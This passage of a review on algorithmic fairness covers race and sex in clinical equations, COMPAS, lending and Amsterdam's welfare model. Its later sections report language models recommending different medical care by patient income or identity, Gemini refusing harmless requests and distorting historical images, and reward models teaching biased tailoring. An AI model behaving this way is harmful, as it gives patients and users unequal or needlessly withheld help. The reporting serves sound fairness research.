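In the third, which assigned seats in the Indian parliament to states, some levels of noise made the expected allocation fairer than the usual allocation. Rounding may explain this, because a state entitled to 2.4 seats always gets 2 under a fixed rule that rounds down, but sometimes gets 3 when noise is added.

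Pujol and colleagues also propose changing the allocation rules for school funding and language assistance to account for the noise, which leaves the privacy protection unchanged. Their results are simulations of what could happen and don't measure the effects of the Census Bureau's actual system.

### Do causal models need less noise?

A model that depends less on individual records needs less noise to protect them. *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (Tople, Sharma and Nori, 2019) argues that causal models have this advantage. It defines a causal model as one that uses only the direct causes of the outcome, while an ordinary model may use every available feature.

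The proof compares how far each model's parameters can move when one record changes. Under its assumptions, this distance is never larger for the causal model than for the ordinary one. Suppose the maximum distance is 0.02 for the causal model and 0.05 for the ordinary model. The required noise is the maximum distance divided by $\varepsilon$, so noise of size 0.05 gives the causal model an $\varepsilon$ of 0.4 and the ordinary model an $\varepsilon$ of 1. To reach an $\varepsilon$ of 1, the causal model needs noise of only 0.02.

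The proof requires strong assumptions: the engineer must know and observe all the direct causes, the sample must be large, and the loss must have a single well-defined minimum, which rules out most neural networks. The proof also applies only to replacement records that follow the same causal relationship as the rest, whereas differential privacy normally covers any record, including one entered incorrectly.

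Tople and colleagues tested membership inference attacks on simulated tables and coloured digits. Random guessing would be 50% accurate. When the test data differed from the training data, attacks on ordinary models were up to 80% accurate on the tables and 66% on the digits. Attacks on causal models were close to 50% accurate on both.

Binkyte and colleagues cite this work as evidence that causal models can provide similar privacy with less loss of usefulness. But the theorem on noise doesn't cover the accuracy lost by excluding features that are not causes. In our pneumonia example, the X-ray is an effect of the disease, so a causal model in this sense could not use it. Tople and colleagues acknowledge that predicting a disease may require its symptoms, but warn that a model that uses symptoms can fail if something else changes them.

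These results don't compare groups, so they don't show whether causal models help small ones. Causal models might help if the same causes have the same effects in everyone. A model could then learn those effects from the large group's records and apply them to the small group, without memorizing anyone's data.

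## What have medicine, courts, lending and welfare shown in practice?

Most of the evidence so far comes from proofs and from tests on stored data. In practice, hospitals, courts, lenders and governments have had to decide whether a formula that affects people may use their race or sex. If it may not, two people whose records are otherwise identical get the same result. In Kusner and colleagues' car insurance example, a formula meets this condition and still treats a group worse, and several of the cases below follow that pattern.

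| Case | What the formula ignores or equalizes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | Ignores race | In use in the United States |
| Lung function | Ignores race | Recommended since 2023 |
| Return of colorectal cancer | Ignores race in one version, uses it in others | Only studied |
| Reoffending | Some scores ignore sex, while COMPAS uses it | In use |
| Credit | Ignores sex, as US law requires | In use, with alternatives only simulated |
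| Welfare screening in Amsterdam | Equalizes wrongful flags across nationalities | Live pilot in 2023, then stopped |

### Kidney function

Laboratories estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. The estimate, called eGFR, approximates how many millilitres of blood the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. The standard 2009 equation calculated eGFR from creatinine, age and sex, and multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. Black participants in the studies used to develop it had better kidney function, on average, than other participants with the same creatinine level.

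The adjustment mattered most for transplants. American patients can start accumulating waiting time once their estimate falls to about 20. If a Black patient's estimate was 18 before the adjustment, it became 20.9 afterward, and the patient had to wait until their kidneys got worse. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that this could delay both referral and listing.

In July 2020, two American kidney organizations set up a task force to reconsider the adjustment. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, the task force worked for ten months and weighed accuracy alongside criteria such as the consequences for care and patients' concerns. It recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt a new equation, fitted without race. The recommendation relied mainly on *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without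 Race* (Inker et al., 2021), which compared estimates from several equations with directly measured kidney function. The table gives the median errors.

| Equation | Black patients | Other patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009, without the adjustment for Black patients | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.5 |

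Removing race from the equation more than doubled the difference between the groups' errors. For Black patients, the new equation's typical error is about as large as the old one's but in the opposite direction. For everyone else, the estimates became less accurate. The two race-free equations have almost the same difference between groups but divide the error differently. *CYSTATIN C* reports that the European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine still supports the 2009 equation without a separate value for Black patients, so European laboratories can use the equation in the second row. Their estimates stay accurate for most Europeans and are least accurate for Black patients.

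A better measurement can reduce this conflict. Cystatin C is a second blood marker whose level depends much less on race. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* pooled tests of equations that combine it with creatinine and found an average bias of 1.8 units in the same direction for both Black and non-Black participants. The figure for Black participants is imprecise, and results varied widely between tests. One equation overestimated kidney function by 9.6 units in Black participants and 4.9 in others.

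In June 2022, the national transplant network required race-neutral estimates for new registrations. This did not help Black patients whom the old equation had already delayed, so transplant centres also had to recalculate the waiting times of people on the list. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible Black patients at one centre. By April 2024, 109 of them had been credited with additional waiting time (mean 2.7 years, median 1.7, maximum 21). Another 104 received no credit because the centre lacked the old laboratory results needed for the correction. The remaining 61 had already received a transplant, left the list or died.

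The correction added no kidneys, so moving some patients up the list moved others down. The new estimates can also harm patients outside transplantation. A doctor who underestimates a Black patient's kidney function may prescribe too low a dose of a drug or turn the patient away as a living donor. A doctor who overestimates another patient's kidney function may diagnose the disease late. The task force accepted less accurate estimates for most patients to stop using race, and the direction of the remaining error helps Black patients reach the transplant list sooner.

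### Lung function

In a lung-function test, a patient blows into a device that measures how much air comes out in the first second. Doctors compare this volume with what they would expect from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. The Global Lung Function Initiative's 2012 equations also used race and predicted lower volumes for Black people.

Suppose the old equations predicted 4.0 litres for a white man and 3.4 litres for a Black man of the same age and height, and that doctors call a result below 80% of the predicted volume abnormal. A Black man who blows 2.9 litres is then normal, at 85%, while a white man who blows 3.1 litres is abnormal, at 78%, although he blew more. If both are compared with a shared value of 3.7 litres, the Black man is at 78% and the white man at 84%, so their classifications swap.

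The American Thoracic Society recommended in 2023 that laboratories stop using race-specific equations. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* points out that the replacement, GLI Global, is a weighted average of the old race-specific equations. It is race-neutral only in that a patient's race no longer determines which equation the laboratory uses.

The old method has the same form as the score in Silva's counterexample, which subtracted the average for a person's own group. Among healthy people, the old method classifies about the same share of each race as abnormal. Whether that is fair depends on why the averages differ. If the cause is inherited body proportions, the adjustment removes a difference irrelevant to disease, but if it is polluted air or poor nutrition, the adjustment treats damaged lungs as normal for that race. The review mentions both genetic ancestry and environmental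 exposure as influences, and no lung-function test can separate them.

*Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* recalculated stored results with the race-neutral GLI Global equations. Severity increased for 621 Black patients (22.8%) and decreased for 7, while it decreased for 1,100 white patients (19.3%) and increased for 10. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* also found that, at a hospital that serves many uninsured patients, the change produced more normal results for white and Hispanic patients and fewer for Black patients.

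In *Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations*, Diao and colleagues (2024) estimated that removing race adjustment could change the classification of breathing impairment for 12.5 million people in the US. The number of Black people classified as having nonobstructive impairment would rise by 141%, while the number of white people classified as having it would fall by 69%. Annual disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for white veterans.

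Diao and colleagues also found that the old and new equations were about equally good at distinguishing who would have symptoms, need care or die. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* found that race-specific equations did not help explain breathlessness or lung damage on CT scans. For lung function, unlike kidney function, removing race seems to reduce accuracy only a little. But these comparisons mostly measure how well an equation ranks patients, not who falls below the cut-off.

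*Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* examined the reclassified patients at one centre. Black patients whose results changed from normal to abnormal later lost lung function at a rate similar to that of Black patients whose results were abnormal under both equations. White patients whose results changed to normal resembled those whose results were normal under both. This suggests that the new classifications are better, but data from a single centre cannot establish that for the whole country.

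Deciding who gains is harder, because an abnormal result can give a Black patient earlier specialist care or a disability payment, but it can also rule out surgery, disqualify the patient from certain jobs or affect insurance.

### Cancer formulas with and without race

After surgery for colorectal cancer, doctors have to decide how closely to monitor patients for recurrence. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) used the records of 4,230 patients to build four models that predict recurrence, none of which was used in treatment. The first ignored race and ethnicity, the second used them as a predictor, the third let race change the effect of the other predictors, and the fourth consisted of a separate model for each group.

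The model without race missed 12.0% of recurrences among Hispanic patients and 3.1% among white patients. The model with race as a predictor missed 9.2% and 7.9%, so the gap shrank from 8.9 percentage points to 1.3. Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race may lead to worse care for minorities, and their results for calibration and several other measures support this. But the gap in missed recurrences shrank mostly because the model missed more of them among white patients, an example of levelling down. White patients' rate rose by 4.8 points, while Hispanic patients' rate fell by only 2.8, which is well within the statistical uncertainty. The third and fourth models did not improve fairness further, probably because the smaller groups had too few patients.

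Race can also be useful when the other data are worse for one group. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examined family history, an important predictor of colorectal cancer that is less reliable in Black participants' records. Suppose 30% of each group has a family history, and the risk of cancer is 6% with one and 2% without. If the records are complete for white patients, those with no recorded history have a risk of 2%. If the records miss half of Black patients' family histories, those with no recorded history have a risk of 2.7%, because some of them do have affected relatives.

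A race-blind formula must give the same estimate to people whose records differ only by race. One study compared such a formula with one that included race and allowed family history to count differently for Black participants. The race-blind formula underestimated Black participants' risk. The formula that included race put more of them in the high-risk group, which would give them better access to screening. This adjustment does not assume any biological difference between races, and better records would make it less necessary.

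### Women's risk of reoffending

The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the use of COMPAS, the score Chouldechova analysed, in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison and cited a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk (ABA Journal, *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*). Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because the company behind COMPAS kept its formula secret, the score described groups rather than him, and the score took gender into account.

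Loomis and the state disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. According to the opinion reproduced in California Courts (2024), Loomis believed that being male counted as a risk factor. The state replied that men and women got the same assessment, and that the program then compared each person with a reference group of the same gender. The state argued that a gender-neutral score would be inaccurate for both men and women, because they reoffend at different rates.

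The court ruled for the state. According to *Criminal Law Recent Case* (2017), it held that using gender served the nondiscriminatory purpose of accuracy and that Loomis had not shown that the judge considered gender. Loomis had not argued that the score violated equal protection, the constitutional rule under which American courts usually review sex classifications, so the court did not decide that question.

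The court also limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may not treat a score as the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely in the community, and the report must carry warnings. One warning is that no study had yet validated the score on people in Wisconsin. Another, which concerns distribution shift, is that users must keep adjusting such tools as populations change.

The state's argument about accuracy does not fit its own account of the method. If COMPAS ranks each person against others of the same sex, women and men get the same distribution of scores, which is demographic parity. A woman who scores 7 out of 10 is riskier than most women, but she may be much less likely to reoffend than a man who scores 7. A judge who interprets the score the same way for both would overestimate her risk. Comparing people within their own sex makes predictions more accurate only if someone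 then converts the scores into probabilities separately for women and men.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports that in Broward County, Florida, fewer than 50% of women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5.

*Gender, Risk Assessment, and Sanctioning* (Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp, 2016) tested a federal risk score that omits sex. Among 14,310 offenders, the score predicted arrests well within each sex, but the probability attached to each score was calculated from women and men together and was too high for women. Both studies measure reoffending by contact with the police after release. If the police treat women more leniently than men, the true difference in reoffending is smaller than it appears.

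A score can overstate women's risk by ignoring sex or by ranking women only against each other. Calibrating it separately for each sex would correct the error and could spare some women a harsher sentence or closer supervision. But men would then get higher estimates than women with the same record, which is what Loomis objected to.

### Credit for women

American law forbids lenders to use sex in credit decisions, and for most loans other than mortgages they generally may not ask applicants their sex. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), an audit of about 80,000 personal loans from a large online platform, notes that lenders therefore leave race and gender out of their models, but that these models can still unintentionally favour some groups.

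Leaving sex out of a lending model can hurt women. Suppose that, among applicants with the same income and credit history, 8% of women and 12% of men default, and three quarters of the applicants are men. A model that cannot use sex estimates an 11% risk for all of them. If the lender refuses anyone above 10%, it refuses the women although their actual risk is 8%. A more accurate model that used sex would approve the women and still refuse the men. With a cut-off of 11.5%, leaving sex out would instead help the men, who would get loans that the more accurate model would deny them.

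*Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (Kelley, Ovchinnikov and Hardoon, 2022) simulated three kinds of law with public data from an international online lender. The first lets lenders collect gender and use it in their models, the second lets them collect it but not use it as a predictor, and the third forbids collecting it. Bans on using gender substantially increased discrimination against women and slightly reduced the lender's profit. Machine-learning models discriminated less than traditional statistical ones under the same rules.

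The second kind of law is a possible compromise. A lender that knows its past borrowers' gender can rebalance its training data between women and men, or choose among models by how they treat women, without giving any model an applicant's gender. Kelley and colleagues found that such steps reduced discrimination, with varying losses of accuracy and profit. Ovchinnikov (2022) recommends in a business school summary, *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending*, that lenders collect protected data responsibly and that lawmakers update the rules. The evidence comes from a simulation on one company's data, so the size of the effect could differ at other lenders.

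Before the study, MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (2019) had already reported one critic's complaint that banks without these data cannot check their own algorithms, and that the public learns of disparities only when customers post about them online. Andrew Selbst, a law professor, warned that simply lifting the ban could let dishonest lenders discriminate openly in ways that are hard to police, and that a model built around two sexes could harm transgender and nonbinary applicants.

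### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to equalize an outcome across groups, which goes further than ignoring an attribute. Its Smart Check model was meant to take over from caseworkers the first screening of welfare applications, which determines which ones need investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and an investigation may delay payment. According to a city adviser's figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

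Amsterdam wanted fewer investigations, a higher share that found real problems, and no bias against vulnerable groups. It had reason to be careful because a national algorithm for detecting childcare-benefit fraud had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. This history comes from the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*.

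Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations. Its 15 features included earlier benefits, assets and the number of registered addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. The city also avoided likely stand-ins for these, such as postal codes, but the first model was still biased. Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and had the city run tests on the real data. The table draws on the results in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The last row is calculated from the others.

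| First model | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Needed investigation, according to the records | 60% | 47% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the fourth, where flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The measures disagree because the recorded base rates differ, as the last row shows. When base rates differ, the theorems of Kleinberg and colleagues and of Chouldechova imply that the groups cannot be equal on all of these measures unless prediction is perfect.

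The city chose the second measure because it wanted every group to bear an equal burden of wrongful investigation. This measure divides the number of wrongly flagged applicants by the size of the whole group, including people whose applications did need investigation. A model that wrongly flagged 14% of each group would satisfy this measure, but it would flag 35% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation and 26% of the Dutch ones.

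The records might also be wrong. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whom the city consulted, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model would learn to associate that group with more fraud. The city acknowledged that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Among applications that had needed investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones, and it did the opposite among applications that had not. This weakens the association between nationality and outcome, much as Makar and D'Amour's weights weaken the association between sex and disease. Before the correction, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones. Afterwards, the two rates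 were nearly equal.

Other differences grew, as flags became less equally reliable for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened. The city had not examined the results for parents. A badly designed model can still improve on several measures at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the case when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

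In the 2023 pilot, the model processed nearly 1,600 real applications. The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, dates the pilot from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Before the correction, it had been biased against men and non-Dutch applicants. It also led to more investigations than the caseworkers had, and was hardly better than they were at finding applications that needed one.

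More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. This difference explains part of the failure, because a threshold that suits the training cases is far too low for the wider population on benefits. The city could have raised the threshold.

The reversed bias is harder to explain. Chance may account for some of it. If half of the 1,600 applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 10% of them, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 22% between the sexes about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

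Lower base rates do not explain the reversal for nationality, so either the model's error rates must also have changed or the investigators must have judged the two groups differently than before. In the earlier data, equal shares of wrongful flags meant a higher false-positive rate for non-Dutch applicants. If those rates had carried over to a population where few people in either group needed investigation, non-Dutch applicants would have been wrongly flagged more often than Dutch applicants.

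The second possibility deserves attention because when the city tested its caseworkers, they too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups as in the pilot. Something in the applications, or in how investigators reach their verdicts, might produce this pattern whoever does the first screening.

All of these figures have limits. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so journalists saw only totals that the city had calculated. The city also could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. The figures still broadly match the city's unpublished internal reports.

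The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. The Algorithm Register now lists Smart Check as out of use. Its entry still describes the model as treating most groups more equally than caseworkers do and selecting applications better, but that description refers to the tests before the pilot.

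Applicants no longer faced a model that flagged too many of them, but they went back to caseworkers whose decisions had also been biased. In a 2024 draft letter to the council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, the city of Amsterdam planned to add random checks to those that staff start because of a suspicion. Random checks are a good way to measure bias because officials who investigate only the people they suspect never learn how many of the others made the same mistakes.

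### Should the formula use the attribute?

One objection to using race is that it is a crude stand-in for the factors that matter. In the hospital study of lung function, patients reported their own race or a technician guessed it. "Black" covered recent immigrants from Africa and the Caribbean as well as people whose families had lived in the United States for generations. An adjustment based on such a category can be right on average and wrong for many individuals. The objection is strongest where a better measurement exists, such as cystatin C for kidney function. Without one, a formula that omits race is also wrong for many individuals, so the objection is weaker.

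A second objection is that the recorded outcomes may reflect people's opinions. In Amsterdam, the outcome the model predicted was partly a caseworker's opinion. Giving such a model an applicant's nationality could help it reproduce caseworkers' prejudices more exactly, which would count as a gain in accuracy. Whether a tumour returns depends less on opinion, although patients with poorer access to care may be diagnosed later or less often. The argument for using race is therefore stronger in the cancer study than it would have been in Amsterdam.

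The legal objection applies even if the statistics are correct. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court considered a pension plan that charged women more because women live longer on average. The court accepted that they do but ruled the plan illegal, because the law protects individuals and many women do not live longer than men. By this reasoning, a man with a clean record should not get a higher risk score just because other men reoffend.

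But a formula that leaves sex out also judges people by a group average, even though it applies the same rule to everyone. It uses the average for women and men together, which is close to the average for men when most of the people in the data are men. The woman whom a lender refuses at an estimated risk of 11% has as much reason to complain that the figure describes other people.

The consequences of a decision also matter. A patient with a low estimate loses little when a cancer formula uses race to offer more screening to people at higher risk. But when a court uses sex to help decide a sentence, a mistake can take away someone's freedom, and the state is officially treating men and women differently. Someone can consistently accept the first use and reject the second, but they should still want the court to know that its score overstates women's risk.

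Collecting an attribute to check a system is easier to defend than using it to decide cases. Amsterdam could discover the bias in Smart Check only because it knew applicants' nationality and gender. Yet the city says in its 2024 letter that it protects against bias by not asking about or recording religion and origin. This prevents caseworkers from acting on the information, but it also prevents auditors from checking whether people of different origins are treated differently.

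In June 2026, Amnesty International called for a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government and asked agencies to stop using them immediately (van Trigt, *Amnesty International*, 2026). Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, thinks that ruling out algorithmic discrimination entirely is almost impossible, partly because people can establish it only after it has happened. She suggests that it may be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

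Stopping the algorithms would not by itself end unequal treatment. In October 2026, Dutch media revealed an internal analysis of the national benefits agency UWV that its board had held since December. According to *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026), the agency's fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly than others. The social affairs minister, Hans Vijlbrief, demanded a thorough investigation and said that a person's "surname or background must play no role at all" in fines. That is a demand for invariance. A difference in how often two groups are fined cannot show whether the agency violated it, so investigators would also have to compare people who broke the same rule in similar circumstances.

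## When should a language or image model ignore who a person is?

A surname should not affect a benefit fine, but personal traits are relevant to some other decisions. A language model, which writes text in response to a prompt, gets some requests whose correct answer depends on a person's sex, age or religion. Training the model to ignore these traits everywhere will therefore make some of its answers wrong.

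### Changing one word in the prompt

The usual test is to write two prompts that differ only in a name, a pronoun or a stated group, and compare the answers. Binkyte and colleagues give the example of a recommendation letter in which "he" becomes "she". If a teacher asks for a letter about Adam, who led the robotics team and came top in statistics, and then replaces "Adam" with "Anna" in the prompt, only the name and pronouns in the letter should change. The model fails the test if it writes that Adam "led" the team but Anna "supported" it.

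Suppose a doctor asks how much of a drug to give an 80-year-old patient with a creatinine level of 1.2 mg/dL, and the dose should be lower when kidney function is below 50. The race-free 2021 equation estimates a kidney function of about 61 for a man and 46 for a woman, so only the woman needs the smaller dose. A model that recommended the same dose for both would pass the substitution test but be wrong about one of them. Legal rules can also differ by sex. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) gives the example of the US military draft, which applies to men but not women.

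Substituting a word is not enough to test counterfactual fairness, just as editing the "sex" field in a patient's record is not. If a woman's CV has a gap from maternity leave, the man's version has the same gap, so a model that penalizes gaps passes the test. Substituting a name can also change more than the tester intended, since a name may suggest a person's age, class or religion as well as their sex.

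Language models usually choose their words partly at random, which further complicates testing. If a model recommends a CT scan in 60% of runs, two runs of the same prompt will disagree 48% of the time. A tester therefore has to run each version of the prompt many times and compare how often each recommendation appears.

Longer answers are harder to compare, because two letters can use different words and still be equally good. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, define the goal in terms of content. Let $H(Y)$ be the conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone of a response $Y$. If prompts $x$ and $x'$ differ only in the person they describe, and the difference is irrelevant to the task, then every possible content $h$ should be about equally likely:

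$$P(H(Y)=h \mid x) \approx P(H(Y)=h \mid x').$$

No formula computes $H$ for free text, so researchers use substitutes. Many benchmarks ask for a multiple-choice answer or a yes-or-no decision, which a program can count. Demir and colleagues also had other language models grade full responses.

### Recognizing real differences

A model can do well on most fairness benchmarks by treating every group alike. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 benchmarks for language models and found that this was true of 32. They built eight new ones that also include questions where the groups really differ.

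| Topic | What the model must decide | Basis of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Which country has a larger share of a religious group | Facts |
| Occupations | Which group is overrepresented in a job | Facts |
| Law | Whether US law permits different treatment | Facts |
| Asylum | Which religious group has a stronger claim of persecution | Facts |
| Assumptions | Which assumption about a person is more harmful | Values |
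| Offensive remarks | Which remark is more harmful | Values |
| Affirmative action | Which group employers should try harder to recruit | Values |
| Cultural appropriation | Who should avoid a practice, such as wearing a war bonnet | Values |

Each benchmark has 1,000 questions where the right answer distinguishes between groups and 1,000 where it does not. In one legal question, a clothing shop bans all headwear, and the model must say whether the shop may forbid an applicant's baseball cap, an applicant's hijab or neither. The right answer is the baseball cap, because American employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice.

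Let $A$ be the number of questions where the groups differ and the model picks the right one. Let $W$ be the number where the groups do not differ but the model picks one anyway. The two measures are

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{1000}, \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+W}.$$

DiffAware measures the share of real differences a model recognizes, and CtxtAware measures how well it avoids inventing others. Random guessing scores about 33% on both. If $A$ is 600 and $W$ is 200, the model scores 60% on DiffAware and 75% on CtxtAware. If an engineer then makes the model more cautious, so that $A$ falls to 300 and $W$ to 50, CtxtAware rises to 86% but DiffAware falls to 30%.

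The ten models that Wang and colleagues tested in late 2024 are now old. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 95% on two earlier benchmarks, BBQ and DiscrimEval, but rarely above 75% on the new measures. Models with more general knowledge had higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores.

The team then gave three of the larger models four instructions to avoid bias, such as a request not to rely on stereotypes. DiffAware fell in nearly every case. Some models switched from the correct answer, that women were overrepresented in an occupation, to the answer that neither sex was. The asylum questions were an exception, perhaps because the instructions made models more likely to answer that one group could claim asylum instead of that neither could.

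The instructions had a much larger effect on the questions about values, but those results are harder to interpret. Someone who opposes affirmative action would not accept the benchmark's answers, so a lower score could reflect a different view rather than a failure to recognize a difference. One of the four instructions also told the model to answer as if all protected characteristics had been removed from the question, and a model that obeys it cannot say which sex is overrepresented in a job. The clearest evidence therefore comes from the factual questions under the milder instructions.

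Wang and colleagues also tried instructions that encouraged models to recognize differences. These raised DiffAware on the questions about values but generally lowered CtxtAware, because the models drew distinctions where they should not have. A general instruction can change how often a model distinguishes between groups, but it does not specify when a distinction is right.

### Patients with the same symptoms

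In medicine, both kinds of mistake can harm patients. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, summarized in Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, Omar and colleagues tested nine language models on 1,000 emergency department cases. They presented each case with 32 different patient backgrounds, keeping the clinical details the same. The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations, or about six per model for each version of a case.

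The models occasionally changed their recommendations when only the patient's background changed. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients and advised no further tests more often for low-income patients. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they also directed Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often than the reference group. They recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ subgroups about six to seven times as often as for other groups. The patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

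Omar and colleagues compared the models' answers with clinical standards and drew on expert feedback to separate justified changes from unjustified ones. They needed this check because patients with the same symptoms sometimes need different care. A homeless patient with a broken leg, for example, may need a different discharge plan from someone who can recover at home. They concluded that neither clinical reasoning nor established guidelines supported the differences they found. The result for income is easier to judge, since a higher income doesn't make a scan more useful for diagnosing the same symptoms.

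Unnecessary care can also harm patients. An invasive procedure can injure them, and a mental health assessment can distract doctors from a physical illness. The study therefore does not simply show that models recommend less care for disadvantaged patients.

*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that the pattern varied by model and task. One, Qwen, recommended transferring uninsured patients more often and estimated that women needed less pain medication. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, found that gender and racial biases were common, and that debiasing algorithms and changes to prompts showed promise as remedies. Wang and colleagues' benchmarks do not cover medicine, but given their results, anyone who uses a debiasing prompt in a hospital should also check that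 the model still adjusts for sex and age where appropriate.

### Google's images of people

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people, about three weeks after introducing the feature. Gizmodo (2024) reported that Gemini had produced images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and had apparently refused to generate images of white people.

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in a company blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But someone who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they ask for, and the tuning "failed to account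 for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

Gemini wrongly kept the mix of people diverse when the historical setting changed. Google could reasonably choose variety for a picture of football players, because no single mix is correct, but the historical record limits the choice for a picture of Viking warriors. A test that measured only how varied the people were would have given the Viking images a high score.

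Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable", according to Michigan Public (2024). Raghavan promised that Google would test the feature extensively before switching it back on. Almost a year later, Gemini's text answers could still fail in a similar way. When Wang and colleagues asked it to suggest actors to play the last emperor of China and told it not to rely on stereotypes, its suggestions included Benedict Cumberbatch.

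### How training can make answers depend on the person

Developers often improve a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a second network called a reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Demir and colleagues found that this process can make answers depend more on the race and sex of the person in the prompt.

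They first tested the reward model on identical responses to different prompts. On average, a response scored about 0.24 points higher when the prompt described a white person instead of a Black person, or a man instead of a woman. This constant difference does not affect training, which compares only responses to the same prompt.

The reward model also scores a response higher when it was written for the person in the prompt. Responses written for men scored 0.38 points higher under the male prompt than under the female one, but responses written for women scored only 0.09 points higher under the male prompt. Apart from the model's general preference for male prompts, a match in gender therefore adds about 0.15 points. A match in race adds about 0.09 points. This second effect does matter, because reinforcement learning then teaches the language model to tailor its answers in the same way.

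The team trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on prompts where race and sex should make no difference. Ordinary reinforcement learning made it more helpful but widened the gap between groups in its yes-or-no decisions on DiscrimEval. It also lowered the model's accuracy on the questions requiring equal treatment in Wang and colleagues' benchmarks. The increase in bias may be larger than in normal development, because the team deliberately started with a model trained on conversations that did not mention people.

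BBQ, which uses multiple-choice questions, did not detect the problem. One of the remedies, which trained the model to give each next word a similar probability under both prompts, did well on multiple-choice tests but showed a flaw in longer answers. When asked about the role of a female change management executive, the model described an expert in gender and inclusion and claimed that women have "stronger empathy". For a male executive, it described an ordinary management job.

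The most successful remedy compares responses under a single prompt. Let $y$ be a response to a prompt $x$ about a woman, and let $y'$ be a response to the same prompt about a man. A simple program turns $y'$ into $\tau(y')$ by replacing "he" with "she", "father" with "mother" and so on. If $r$ is the reward model's score, training penalizes

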